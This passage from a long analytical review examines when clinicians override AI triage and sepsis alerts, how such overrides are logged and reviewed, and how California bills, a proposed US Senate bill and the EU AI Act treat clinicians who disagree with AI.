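In one case the clinicians missed, an 87-year-old woman's weight reading was 72 kilograms, and most of them rated it not an issue. Sentinel rated it urgent, citing her discharge from hospital the day before, her use of a diuretic for fluid retention, and a gain of more than three kilograms in about two days. Both doctors agreed that the reading was at least urgent. A clinician who overrode Sentinel here would have been relying on less information than it had.

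There are reasons to doubt these verdicts. The two doctors could read Sentinel's reasoning before deciding, and the experiments on automation bias suggest this could have swayed them. AnsibleHealth, the company that built Sentinel, paid for the study, and the clinicians who rated the readings are among its authors. The raters also worked fast, taking a median of 7 to 28 seconds per reading, and any two of them chose the same level only about 60% of the time, so their ratings were an unreliable standard that could err in either direction.

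The review also did not cover the 38 readings that Sentinel rated as less urgent than the clinicians did, which could be the more dangerous disagreements. If the majority was right, Sentinel missed 12 of the 104 readings that needed attention within a day and raised 52 false alarms. If a missed case (M) is 20 times as bad as a false alarm (F), Sentinel's errors total 292F, with 240F from misses and 52F from false alarms. A simple rule with fixed limits, which the study also tested, missed only two readings but raised 148 false alarms, for a total of 188F. On these numbers, Sentinel does better only if a missed case is less than about ten times as bad as a false alarm. The calculation is unfair to Sentinel in one respect, because it ignores that staff who receive nearly three times as many false alarms will probably pay less attention to each alarm.

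In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, Heerschap, Foote and colleagues (2026) show why an overall rate of under-triage can mislead. They tested two triage tools based on language models on 10,030 emergency department cases. The better tool rated 13.1% of all patients as less urgent than the reference did, but 67.1% of the patients in the most urgent category. Nearly all of those errors were by one level. A nurse who had learned that the tool was usually cautious would need to override it most often for the sickest patients.

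### How people change after repeated use

Most experiments on automation bias last one sitting, but a nurse may see alerts from the same model for years. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) separates the effects that repeated exposure can have. In an invented example, 73% of patients do well when their doctors have never used a tool, 76% when the doctors are using it for the first time, 70% when they have used it for a year, and 68% when they have just lost it after a year's use.

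| Effect | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | First use against never using it | +3 points |
| Habituation | Long use against first use | −6 points |
| Global | Long use against never using it | −3 points |
| Skilling | Losing it after long use against never using it | −5 points |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. A short trial of this tool would show a benefit of three points, and a hospital that bought it on that evidence would eventually get worse results. The reverse can also happen if users gradually learn when the tool is wrong.

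A common trial design makes this harder to detect. Researchers show each doctor the tool's advice for a random selection of patients and hide it for the rest. But using the tool may change how the doctor decides without it, so her unaided decisions no longer show how she would work if she had never used it. Wang and Baiocchi show that this design gives biased results when automation bias or alert fatigue grows over time, or when users gradually learn how far to trust the tool. They propose assigning some clinicians to use the tool throughout, some never to use it, and others to start or stop at different times. SCREEN's wards started at different times but none stopped, so the trial could not show what happens when staff lose an alert they have come to rely on. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice, more than half of them medical, and found that only 51 dealt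 with changes in users' behaviour.

This limits how well the vignette experiments can predict behavior on hospital wards. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study had no history with the biased model, and the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row. A nurse who has spent a year closing mostly false alerts may be less likely to accept a wrong alert than the experiments suggest, and more likely to dismiss a correct one. A new colleague on the same ward might still trust every alert.

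### Overriding a crisis score

There is almost no direct evidence on whether overriding ventilator scores saves lives. As far as Han and Koch knew, no one in New York officially used SOFA during the first surge, and clinicians who rationed informally often had no score to override.

The rehearsals and simulations described earlier do not show whether overriding an algorithm helps or harms patients. Washington's triage teams worked without a SOFA score, so nobody knows whether they would have improved on one. The Dutch teams' patients were fictitious and had no outcomes. Bartenschlager and colleagues compared whole policies and did not test exceptions that a doctor might make to them.

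Researchers could test overrides without waiting for another shortage. They could give triage teams the records of past patients who all received ventilators, such as those Wunsch and colleagues used, and ask them to rank the patients by score, then adjust the ranking as they saw fit. Each change would move one patient up and another down, and the records would show whether each had lived. If the patients who moved up survived more often than those they displaced, the overrides would have been worth allowing, at least on average. Some teams should also rank the patients before seeing any scores, because a score might bias a triage officer as wrong AI suggestions biased the radiologists.

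Such a study would still omit what doctors learn at the bedside, which is the main reason to let them object. Researchers could capture this knowledge by asking treating doctors, in ordinary times, to predict whether each new ICU patient will survive and to say what they know that the score leaves out. The researchers could then check whether the doctors' predictions were more accurate than predictions based on SOFA, and whether doctors who were confident that the score was wrong were usually right.

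## How disagreements are recorded and reviewed

To judge whether a clinician was right to disagree with a score, a reviewer needs a record made before the outcome was known. Alert software produces part of this record automatically, but in crisis triage staff have to write it themselves while under severe strain.

### What a triage record contains

A complete file on a triage decision would contain the score and the measurements behind it, the decision, the names of those who made it or agreed with it, any appeal and its result, and the findings of any later audit. Each protocol requires only some of this. Under the University of California working group's rules, the triage team keeps records, the family gets a written explanation, and a review committee examines every reallocation. New York's guidelines add a periodic review of past cases. Germany's triage law, now void, also required documentation.

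ASPR TRACIE's template asks for a second doctor's name in one situation. After a bombing or a crash, a surgeon may discover during an operation that the patient cannot survive, or could survive only with efforts that would deprive other patients of their chance. The surgeon should then document the decision in the medical record, along with the name of the physician who concurred. In a longer shortage, the ICU director and the chief medical officer report their decisions to the incident commander, who runs the hospital's emergency response. The template provides for neither an appeal nor a later audit, so these notes may be all a reviewer has. The reviewer would know from the concurring physician's name whom to ask, but not whether that physician examined the patient or only agreed by phone.

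A patient's medical record also leaves out the other patients. A reviewer who opens the chart of a woman who was refused a ventilator can check her platelet count, but cannot see who got the ventilator or how that person scored. To show this, the hospital needs a separate log of each round of triage that lists every candidate, each candidate's priority and the number of free ventilators. Implicit triage leaves the poorest record, perhaps only a one-line note that a breathing tube would not help.

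### What alert software stores

An alert log typically records when the alert appeared, who received it and how that person responded. Health Samurai's *Feedback Sections*, the documentation for a commercial health-data platform, lists the fields the company included to meet federal certification requirements: the intervention, the action taken, the user's feedback, the user, the date and the location. ONC, which runs the certification program, has since cut back its requirements, so the list shows what software can store, but some of these fields may no longer be required. The list has no field for the patient's outcome, so a reviewer would have to find that in the chart.

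Some systems don't record why a clinician overrode an alert. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, a physician, a pharmacist and a nurse reviewed 382 medication alerts from one such system and had to add a "nondecidable" category for cases they might be unable to judge.

Gaps in a log can also mislead reviewers. Northern Light Health's *Possible Adult Sepsis Alerts* (2025), instructions for emergency nurses, explains that after a sepsis alert the software will not show another for the same patient for 48 hours, unless the patient goes into shock. A reviewer who finds no alerts on the second day therefore cannot conclude that the patient was doing well.

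Other entries reflect how the software works more than what anyone thought. In the children's intensive care unit described earlier, *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* traced some of the many repeat alerts to nurses who had not completed a screening form as the software required. Routine respiratory treatments set off about 15% of the alerts.

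### How far to trust the recorded reasons

Most research on override reasons concerns medication alerts. It suggests that menus produce tidy data of doubtful accuracy. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides* (2018) examined six intensive care units at a large American hospital, where staff could override an alert without explanation or pick a reason from a menu. They picked "inaccurate warning" for only 268 of 26,501 overrides. Reviewers then read the charts for 93 of these:

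| Type of alert | Overrides reviewed | Appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 48 | 40 |
| Dose | 30 | 21 |
| Interaction between two drugs | 15 | 0 |

In all 15 interaction cases, the warning was accurate. The doctors may have meant that the risk was acceptable because intensive care staff were watching the patient closely, but the software did not let them add a comment if they chose a reason from the menu. The allergy overrides were mostly right, but staff corrected the patient's allergy list in only one case, so the same false alert could appear the next time someone prescribed the drug.

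Many of the override reasons offered in menus explain very little. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers about 4.2 million overridden alerts at two Saudi hospitals. Staff gave no reason for 38% of them and chose "physician approved override" for another 43%, which records that a doctor agreed but not why. They typed a reason for fewer than one in 200, and about two thirds of those entries were meaningless, such as "Gjgfh".

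Other override reasons record what the doctor intends to do. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of 496 overridden interaction alerts in primary care, the most common reason was "will monitor as recommended", at 44%. A reviewer would have to look for the later blood test to find out whether the monitoring happened. Doctors chose "other" 98 times and explained it 18 times. In *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, Wright, McEvoy and colleagues note that some reasons pass responsibility to another person, who often cannot see them. If a doctor enters that the pharmacist will monitor the patient, the pharmacist may never find out.

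Making the field compulsory doesn't solve this. The chronic kidney disease (CKD) alert in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* stopped doctors from continuing until they accepted it, deferred it or gave a reason for overriding it. Some typed useful corrections, such as "Does not have CKD", but one typed "x". Deferring required no reason, and doctors deferred 15% of the alerts, possibly in some cases to avoid giving one.

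Typed comments are still worth reading, especially the irritable ones. *Cranky comments* reports that override comments exposed malfunctions in 26% of the active alert rules in one system. Searching for a simple list of irritable words helped to find the comments that pointed to malfunctions, and even a hospital with few analysts could do this.

### One sepsis override as a full record

The following record is invented. The patient is a man of 68, two days after bowel surgery.

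| Field | Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Version 2, trained on this hospital's patients; alert threshold 20 | Which software and settings produced the alert? |
| Inputs at 02:10 | Pulse 112, breathing rate 22, temperature 37.9°C, white cell count from the evening before; no lactate result | What information did the model have? |
| Output | Score 31; alert shown at 02:10, opened at 02:14 | How strong was the warning, and when did anyone see it? |
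| Treatment already begun | No cultures, antibiotics or extra fluids | Did staff already suspect sepsis? |
| Person's role | Ward nurse; protocol requires blood tests within an hour unless a doctor agrees to wait | Who could authorise the override? |
| Reason | Menu: "other cause likely". Typed: "pain 8/10, missed 22:00 dose, pulse 84 when comfortable" | What did the nurse know that the model did not? |
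| Action | Pain relief at 02:20; pulse 92 at 02:50; no blood tests | What did staff do instead? |
| Who was told | Resident doctor, by phone at 02:17; agreed, and asked for another check at 04:00 | Who shared the decision? |
| Outcome | No check until 08:00, when temperature was 38.8°C; antibiotics at 08:40; cultures positive; three days in intensive care, then recovery | What happened to the patient? |
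| Reviewer's verdict | Override reasonable; missed check was not; eight-hour mute after the alert too long | What should the hospital change? |

The model field has to identify the version because the same score can mean different things in different versions. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that the first version of Epic's model is a regression with fixed coefficients, while the second combines many decision trees. A reviewer would need to know which version produced the score of 31 to judge how worrying it was.

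The man's poor outcome doesn't show whether the nurse was wrong. She had a plausible explanation for his pulse, tested it, and had the doctor's agreement. The failure came at 04:00, when nobody went back, and no second alert could appear before 10:10 because of the mute. The reviewer would probably have blamed her if he or she had seen only the alert, the click and the positive culture. Reviewers can guard against hindsight by judging the override before they read the outcome.

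Few nurses would fill in ten fields at two in the morning to record a disagreement. Software can fill in the model, the inputs, the times and the treatment already ordered, so the nurse only has to type one line giving her reason and name the doctor she called.

### Alerts that come after the doctor has acted

The field for treatment already begun is easy to leave out, but without it a hospital can badly misjudge its model. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured the size of this error for the first Epic model at the University of Michigan. They took each patient's highest score up to a given moment, checked how well it separated patients with sepsis from the rest, and then repeated the test using earlier moments.

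| Scores counted | Accuracy (0.5 is chance) | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any sign that staff had begun to act | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The researchers treated an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that staff had begun to act. In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff placed one of these orders before the patient met the criteria. When the researchers excluded scores produced after the order, the model did no better than guessing.

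One likely cause of the drop in accuracy is that Epic's model uses antibiotics as an input. Another is that the record contains less information early in a stay. For patients who developed sepsis, it held a median of 22 orders at the first sign of treatment and 79 by the time they met the criteria. To separate the two causes, the researchers built a simple model that ignored clinicians' orders. Its accuracy fell from 0.60 to 0.51 in the same comparison, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. So some of Epic's drop comes from predicting earlier, and the rest may come from the model's reliance on what staff had done.

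The study covers one medical centre, and a lactate test does not prove that a doctor was thinking of sepsis. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*) that other organisations using the model in different workflows had published evidence that it improved patient outcomes. Those results could also be right, because an alert might still prompt staff to follow through on a treatment they had only begun to consider.

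Someone reviewing overrides could draw the wrong conclusion from the first row of the table. A hospital that judged the model by its accuracy over the whole stay would think it very good, and might conclude that doctors who dismissed its alerts were careless, when many of them would already have been treating the patient.

The recorded start of sepsis can mislead in a similar way. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read vignettes based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition, which many models learn to predict. An alert three hours before that point would go into the log as an early warning, even though it came about four hours after these clinicians would, on average, have started antibiotics.

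### What outcomes cannot show

Acting on a prediction changes the data that reviewers later use to test it. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would develop sepsis without early treatment. Staff treat all 100 early and prevent sepsis in ten of the 40. The log now contains 30 correct alerts and 70 false ones, so the model looks less accurate than it was. If the hospital retrains the model on this log, it will rate patients like those ten as low risk.

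Conversely, a false alert can appear correct. Some definitions of sepsis count blood cultures and a course of antibiotics as evidence of infection, so an alert that prompts staff to order both can help a patient meet the definition.

When a clinician overrides an alert, nobody sees what the recommended action would have done. If the nurse in the invented record had drawn blood at 02:30, the man might have had antibiotics hours earlier and stayed out of intensive care, or a normal result might have reassured everyone until morning. Comparing him with patients whose nurses followed the alert has the same weakness as the TREWS comparison, because nobody assigned the overrides at random.

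Silent alerts, which the software generates without showing them to doctors, help with part of this problem. The trial behind *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* used them for a comparison group. Doctors who saw the alerts ordered what was recommended for 49.9% of patients, against 34.6% in the comparison group, even though they overrode most of the alerts. Some of them apparently closed the alert and then placed the order elsewhere in the record, so a log of clicks on the alerts alone would have missed those orders.

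In crisis triage, refusing a patient a ventilator can make a prediction of death come true. Suppose a hospital refuses ventilators to 50 patients in New York's lowest-priority group and all 50 die. An audit would count the score as right every time. Yet Wunsch and colleagues found that 39% of patients in that group who had received ventilators survived, which would be about 20 of the 50. When a patient dies without a ventilator, her family cannot show that the score was wrong about her.

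Triage records can reveal some mistakes. An auditor can recalculate the scores and check whether the team treated similar patients alike, or lowered one group's priority more often than another's. A few patients refused a ventilator may survive or get one later, but they are unlikely to be typical of the rest. So testing the predictions requires records from times without a shortage, like those Wunsch and colleagues used.

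### Who should see the names

A reviewer usually needs to know who overrode an alert. In the intensive care study, only 22 of 493 clinicians chose "inaccurate warning", and one resident chose it 24 times. A reviewer could have asked that resident what was wrong with the alerts, since the chart might not include the explanation and an anonymous total would not.

Staff who fear discipline, as Melissa Beebe did, have reason to dislike this. Lawsuits are another worry. Relias Media's *Did EP Override Safety Prompt for No Apparent Reason?* warns emergency physicians that an unexplained override helps a patient's lawyer argue negligence, and advises them to explain their thinking in their notes if the software has no field for it. This helps both doctors and reviewers, but a note written with a lawsuit in mind may leave out doubts that a safety reviewer would want to know about. If clinicians follow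 an alert they disagree with to avoid blame, the record won't show their disagreement.

A hospital could ease the conflict by letting a small review group see names and giving managers only totals. This works only if staff believe the group will not pass the names on.

### Limits on override data in the Right to Override Act

The *Right to Override Act*, a bill that Senators Markey and Blumenthal introduced in the U.S. Senate on October 9, 2025, would put a restriction of this kind into federal law. It defines override data as any data about either following or departing from the output of an AI decision-support system, including metadata and audit data. Employers would have to adopt a policy that prohibits sharing such data about a specific professional, or about a group whose members' identities someone could reasonably infer.

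The second part could matter a great deal on small wards. The TREWS finding about dismissals in the evening and at night would identify nobody because it came from five hospitals, but the same finding for a ward with a single night doctor would identify that doctor.

The bill makes exceptions for telling patients about decisions in their own care, and for civil, criminal or administrative actions over malpractice, negligence or any violation of law. It would therefore do little for a doctor whose main fear is a lawsuit. It would let hospitals review how well the AI performs, and require them to consider staff feedback about outputs that often need overriding.

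The bill doesn't define "sharing". If the word covers passing a named record from one hospital employee to another, a safety team could count the overrides of a faulty alert but might struggle to discuss a particular one with the people who know why it happened. If it covers only disclosure outside the hospital, a manager could still read the names. Congress or the health department would have to clarify the term before a hospital could safely design its reviews around the law.

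### Logs under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires that high-risk AI systems be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work in use. High-risk systems include AI for emergency patient triage and AI in medical devices that an outside body must assess. The requirement doesn't apply to a SOFA table on paper, because it is not an AI system.

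Both the company that provides a system and the hospital that uses it must keep the automatic logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose. This must be at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. The logging rules do not specifically require a clinician's reason for an override, so a hospital could comply and still be unable to explain why its staff disagreed with the software.

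As passed, the Act applies these duties from August 2, 2026 to systems on its list of high-risk uses, which includes emergency triage, and from August 2, 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 at the latest.

Six months of records is enough to review a ward's recent overrides, but not enough for many negligence claims, which patients can bring years after treatment. It is also too little to find out whether staff who have used an alert for a year respond to it differently from staff who are new to it.

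## What the law says about clinicians who disagree with AI

When a log shows that a nurse overrode an alert, the consequences for her depend on three legal questions: whether she was allowed to override it, whether her employer may punish her for it, and who pays if the patient is harmed. A nurse who was allowed to ignore a sepsis alert may still lose her job over it, and she may be sued even if her job is safe.

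California's legislature passed bills on all three questions in 2026. On September 30, Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1979, which addresses the first, and vetoed AB 2575, which addressed the other two. Unions had pressed him to sign nine AI bills. Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that he signed seven and vetoed two that would have protected health care workers.

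### Room for independent judgement

California already allowed only licensed people to practise medicine. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) says that doctors may use AI as a tool but must still meet the standard of care, meaning the skill and care that reasonably careful doctors would use in similar circumstances. A doctor can't defend a bad treatment just by saying that software recommended it. But these rules govern doctors and don't set how much freedom hospitals must give them to disagree with the software.

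The final text in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026) requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that licensed staff can still exercise independent professional judgement whenever a clinical decision support system informs a patient's care. This covers nurses as well as doctors, but only within their scope of practice, the tasks their licence allows. A nurse in Adam Hart's position could rely on it to object to fluids, but not to order a different drug.

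The law also bars AI from independently performing any clinical function that requires a licence, and from directing unlicensed staff in performing one. For example, a hospital could not have software guide an unlicensed assistant through an assessment reserved for nurses. AB 1979 does not list these functions, so licensing laws determine what they are. Reminders and routine messages to patients are exempt.

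These bans cover any tool that includes AI, but the duty to take reasonable steps applies only to AI systems whose output aids decisions about the timing of care, diagnosis or treatment. The duty clearly covers a machine-learned sepsis model but not a SOFA table on paper. An alert that appears whenever the pulse passes 90 is a harder case, because California defines AI as a system that infers from its input how to generate an output, and a lawyer could argue that a fixed rule does not do this.

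An earlier version of the bill was stricter on hospitals. In April, according to the Medical Board of California's summary, it required them to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on a system's output, and that a licensed professional actually exercised independent judgement in approving any decision based on one. The California Hospital Association objected that this made the hospital answerable for something only the clinician could do, and called the duty "structurally unenforceable". It also complained that the definitions covered everything from a deterioration score to a discharge summary. The association dropped its opposition after the legislature softened the wording, and its bill tracker entry, *AB 1979 (Bonta, D-Alameda)*, lists its final position as neutral.

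If the doctors on a ward approved every AI recommendation without reading it, the hospital would violate the April version of the bill but might comply with the final one, because the doctors could have disagreed. The bill's author, Assembly member Mia Bonta, had cited the experiment described earlier, in which a biased model made clinicians less accurate, as evidence that having a human in the loop is no panacea. The final law protects clinicians' freedom to check the AI but doesn't require anyone to find out whether they do. The hospitals had a point, though, because a doctor who agrees with every recommendation may have examined every patient first, and an inspector would struggle to distinguish that doctor from one who approved them all unread.

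Much will depend on what counts as a reasonable step, which the law does not define. A protocol that requires a nurse to phone a doctor before skipping a blood test probably leaves enough room for judgement, at least if the doctor can be reached. A protocol that requires fluids after every alert, without exception, would be much harder to defend.

Enforcement is also limited. The medical boards can act against a physician who breaks the law, and a licensing board can ask a court to stop a violation that amounts to practising without a licence. Regulators keep their other existing powers. AB 1979 sets no specific penalty for a hospital that fails to take reasonable steps, and it gives a nurse no new way to complain if her hospital punishes her for using her judgement.

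Newsom signed SB 503, a related bill on biased AI. According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), it requires developers and the organisations that use their systems to identify, document and reduce specified risks of bias. The organisations must also keep monitoring for bias. The version that legislative staff described in June covered systems that support clinical decisions or the allocation of health care resources. These could include an AI tool for rationing ventilators.

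### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is more explicit about overriding. Its article on human oversight requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing a system can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard, override or reverse its output, and stop it. A separate article requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

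The word "authority" matters most for a nurse who needs a doctor's permission to set aside an alert. If she is the only person watching the system, the hospital has not given oversight to someone who can exercise it. The hospital could let her override the alert, or it could make a doctor responsible for oversight and still require her to get permission. The Act does not entitle every member of staff who sees an output to reject it.

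The Act's list of high-risk uses includes emergency patient triage, so it covers software that assigns urgency levels to people arriving at an emergency department. A model that monitors patients already on a ward fits that description less well, but it may still be high-risk as a medical device. The oversight duties follow the same timetable as the logging duties described earlier.

### Whether there is time to check

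Under American federal law, a clinician's ability to check a recommendation helps determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the software as a medical device. Since 2016, the law has exempted some decision-support software for professionals. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation and so does not have to rely primarily on the software.

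This condition is hard to meet in an emergency. A doctor choosing between two blood pressure drugs at a routine appointment can read the guideline that the software cites and compare it with the patient's history. If the patient is collapsing, the doctor may have only a minute, which may not be enough to read a full explanation on the screen. The FDA's guidance, revised in January 2026, therefore treats urgency as a reason to doubt that a clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation. The 2022 version gave an alert for a life-threatening condition such as sepsis as an example of software that the agency regulates.

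FDA regulation requires the maker to meet the agency's rules for a device. It does not give clinicians a right to override the software, and a hospital can attach a strict protocol to either a regulated or an exempt product. The FDA's reasoning is still relevant to California's law, because a nurse who has no time to look at the patient can exercise little independent judgement, whatever her hospital's policy allows.

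### Protection from the employer

AB 2575 would have given clinicians who disagreed with AI protection from their employers. In the spring, the bill required hospitals to tell staff that they could override an AI system when their professional judgement called for it. By June, as LegiScan's *Assembly Bill No. 2575* (2026) shows, the legislature had replaced this notice with a right to request a list of the hospital's AI systems and information about how they worked. The final version, in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026), contained neither the notice nor the right to request information.

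It still declared that workers who provide direct patient care should be free to use their professional judgement, and it barred employers from retaliating against them "based solely" on overriding or relying on an AI system. Protecting workers who relied on AI would have helped a nurse who followed an alert that turned out to be wrong. Workers could complain to the Labor Commissioner, the state official who enforces employment law, and the commissioner could investigate, issue citations and order temporary relief.

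The bill left other professional duties in place. Staff still had to meet the standard of care, stay within their scope of practice and follow the employer's written policies. But there was an exception for any policy that required a worker to accept an AI system's output or refrain from overriding it. Suppose a hospital dismissed a nurse for skipping a blood test after a sepsis alert. Under AB 2575, much would have depended on its reason:

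- If the hospital objected only to the override, the dismissal would have been unlawful.
- If it dismissed her because she had not examined the patient, it could have argued that she failed to meet the standard of care.
- If it relied on a protocol that forbade nurses to set aside the alert, the protocol would not have counted as a duty she had broken.

The third case would have changed hospital practice most. The evidence on sepsis protocols suggests good reasons to make some responses compulsory, such as a quick examination. The bill might have allowed a rule that a nurse must examine any patient who triggers an alert, since she can examine him and still disagree with the software. A rule that she must draw blood is closer to requiring her to defer to it. The bill would also have treated similar tools differently. A hospital could have disciplined a nurse for ignoring a NEWS2 score she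 had added up by hand, which is not AI, but perhaps not for ignoring the same warning from a machine-learned score.

### What the unions and hospitals argued

The California Nurses Association and the California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored the bill. In legislative analyses published by CalMatters, the nurses argued that hospitals choose the technology and require staff to rely on it, but clinicians often bear the consequences when it fails. The bill's author, Assembly member Liz Ortega, said employers press staff to defer to AI, and staff then face blame for following bad recommendations. National Nurses United said the bill affirmed health workers' right to override unsafe outputs without fear of retaliation.

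The bill's opponents included the California Hospital Association, the California Medical Association, Kaiser Permanente and the University of California, which runs the hospital where Melissa Beebe works. They argued that clinicians already had full oversight of AI tools, and that hospitals reviewed each tool before using it and monitored it afterwards. They said the bill would create a protected class of workers who could make subjective decisions without accountability. They also warned that it might lead hospitals to withdraw useful tools, including sepsis alerts, and that its compliance costs would fall hardest on hospitals serving poorer patients.

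The California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), a coalition letter to the state senate dated August 18, warns that a hospital could face liability for correcting a clinician's mistake through peer review or discipline. A spokesman for the association similarly told Capitol Weekly that, under the bill, a clinician whose override harmed a patient would be "insulated from remedial actions".

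The final text does not support the strongest version of this claim. A hospital could still have disciplined a nurse for failing to meet the standard of care, even if the failure involved an override. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), which licenses therapists, recorded its members' early worry that the bill would move all accountability from workers to employers, then noted that later wording preserved professional duties. Over the summer, the legislature added more of these duties and allowed the commissioner to consider an employer's other reasons for acting. It also dropped the disclosure rules that the August letter attacked.

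But the opponents had found a real difficulty, because a clinician's override and her alleged mistake can be the same act. Suppose a nurse attributes a patient's fast pulse to pain, sets aside the alert, and turns out to be wrong. If the hospital disciplines her, it will say she judged badly, and she will say it punished her for disagreeing with the software. The word "solely" doesn't settle which of them is right.

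The unions could reply that hospitals would lose little under the bill if clinicians really had the final say already. That is partly fair, because a hospital that calls an alert advisory should not need the power to punish someone merely for rejecting the advice. But it does need to be able to deal with a nurse who repeatedly rejects good advice without looking at the patient, and the dispute was largely over whether the hospital could prove it had acted for that reason.

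### Why the governor vetoed it

According to Nonalgorithmic, Newsom objected in his veto message that the retaliation rules would have the Labor Commissioner decide questions about clinical standards, which are outside that office's expertise.

The legislature had tried to keep the commissioner from having to judge clinical care. Its bill said that the commissioner did not have to make a final decision on whether a worker had met her clinical duties, and that the commissioner's finding would not determine a malpractice case or action against her licence. But in the case of the nurse and the fast pulse, the commissioner would still have had to decide whether the hospital's clinical complaint was genuine or a pretext, which is hard to do without some view of whether her judgement was reasonable. A panel of nurses and doctors could have advised the commissioner on such cases, but the bill did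 not provide for one.

This was the second veto of such a bill. In 2022 the legislature passed AB 858, which would have let hospital staff override health information technology without fear of retaliation. Newsom vetoed it at the request of its author and sponsor.

The veto leaves California clinicians with the protections they already had, such as union contracts and general employment law. AB 1979 may help them indirectly, because a nurse could argue that a hospital that disciplines people for overriding alerts has not taken reasonable steps to preserve their judgement. But a regulator or court would have to accept that argument, and a threat of dismissal can change how she acts long before either rules.

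### The federal Right to Override Act

The Right to Override Act, the Senate bill mentioned earlier, would require employers across the country to have policies that let health care professionals promptly override the output of AI decision support. Employers would also have to involve workers through committees, and could not retaliate against professionals for overriding.

The requirement that an override be timely addresses a weakness in many hospital policies. A nurse who must reach a doctor before setting aside a sepsis alert has little practical freedom if the protocol requires a blood draw within one hour and the doctor calls back after two. If staff on several wards keep overriding the same alert, the committees could also ask the hospital to change it, so that each nurse does not have to defend the same decision alone.

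The bill would face some of the same difficulties as AB 2575, because someone would still have to distinguish a protected override from poor care. It has not become law. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Who pays when the patient is harmed

A patient injured after a clinician follows a bad AI recommendation might sue the clinician, the hospital and the company that made the software. Each defendant has a reason to blame the others. Under AB 316, a 2025 California law, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

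AB 2575 would also have ruled out a defence called superseding cause. A defendant using this defence argues that someone else's later conduct was so extraordinary and unforeseeable that the defendant should not be responsible for what followed. A software company might admit that its model gave a dangerous recommendation but argue that no competent doctor would have followed it.

The defence matters because it can remove a defendant's liability altogether. Suppose a patient suffers $1 million of harm, and a jury would put 40% of the fault on the developer and 60% on the doctor. The developer owes $400,000 if each pays in proportion to fault, but nothing if the doctor's failure to override counts as a superseding cause. The real rules on sharing damages are more complicated. The labour federation argued that such all-or-nothing rulings would let companies build and sell systems without enough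 regard for safety.

Under AB 2575, defendants could still have presented evidence that someone else was partly at fault, or that they had taken reasonable precautions, such as clearly warning the hospital about the system's limitations. For example, a company could have cited its warning to a hospital not to rely on its sepsis model for leukaemia patients. The ban also would not have applied to malpractice suits against individual licensed clinicians.

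Newsom's message did not mention this part of the bill, so it is unclear whether he would sign it separately. Without it, developers and hospitals can still try the defence but may find it hard to win. The experiments on automation bias show that clinicians often accept wrong advice from AI, so a company would struggle to argue that doing so is extraordinary. The defence would probably work best where the error was glaring, such as a recommendation of a hundred times the normal dose. It would help a hospital less than a developer when the hospital employs the clinician, because American employers are generally liable for their staff's negligence at work.

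European law already goes further on this point. Under the EU's product liability rules, the maker of a defective product cannot reduce what it owes an injured person because a third party also contributed to the harm, though it may be able to recover some of the money from that third party afterwards. A revised directive, which applies to products sold from December 9, 2026, makes clear that software counts as a product. A patient would still have to show that the software was defective, and missing some cases does not necessarily make a sepsis model defective.

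### How jurors judge a doctor who departs from AI advice

American courts have decided few cases that show whether a doctor is legally safer following an AI's advice or overriding it. A July 2023 article cited by California's legislative staff found that no US court had yet considered liability for injuries caused by relying on AI-generated information. Researchers have therefore asked members of the public to judge hypothetical cases.

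In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 American adults a story about a doctor who chose a drug dose after receiving AI advice and harmed the patient. They varied whether the AI recommended the standard dose or an unusual one, and whether the doctor followed the advice. When the AI recommended the standard dose, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, rejecting it and giving standard care did not protect the doctor in the same way.

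The participants seem to have treated the AI's recommendation as some evidence of what a reasonable doctor might do, even when it differed from usual practice. This casts doubt on the common assumption that standard treatment is always the legally safest choice for a doctor. A doctor who is sure that an unusual recommendation is wrong should still reject it, but she cannot assume that jurors will give her much credit for doing so.

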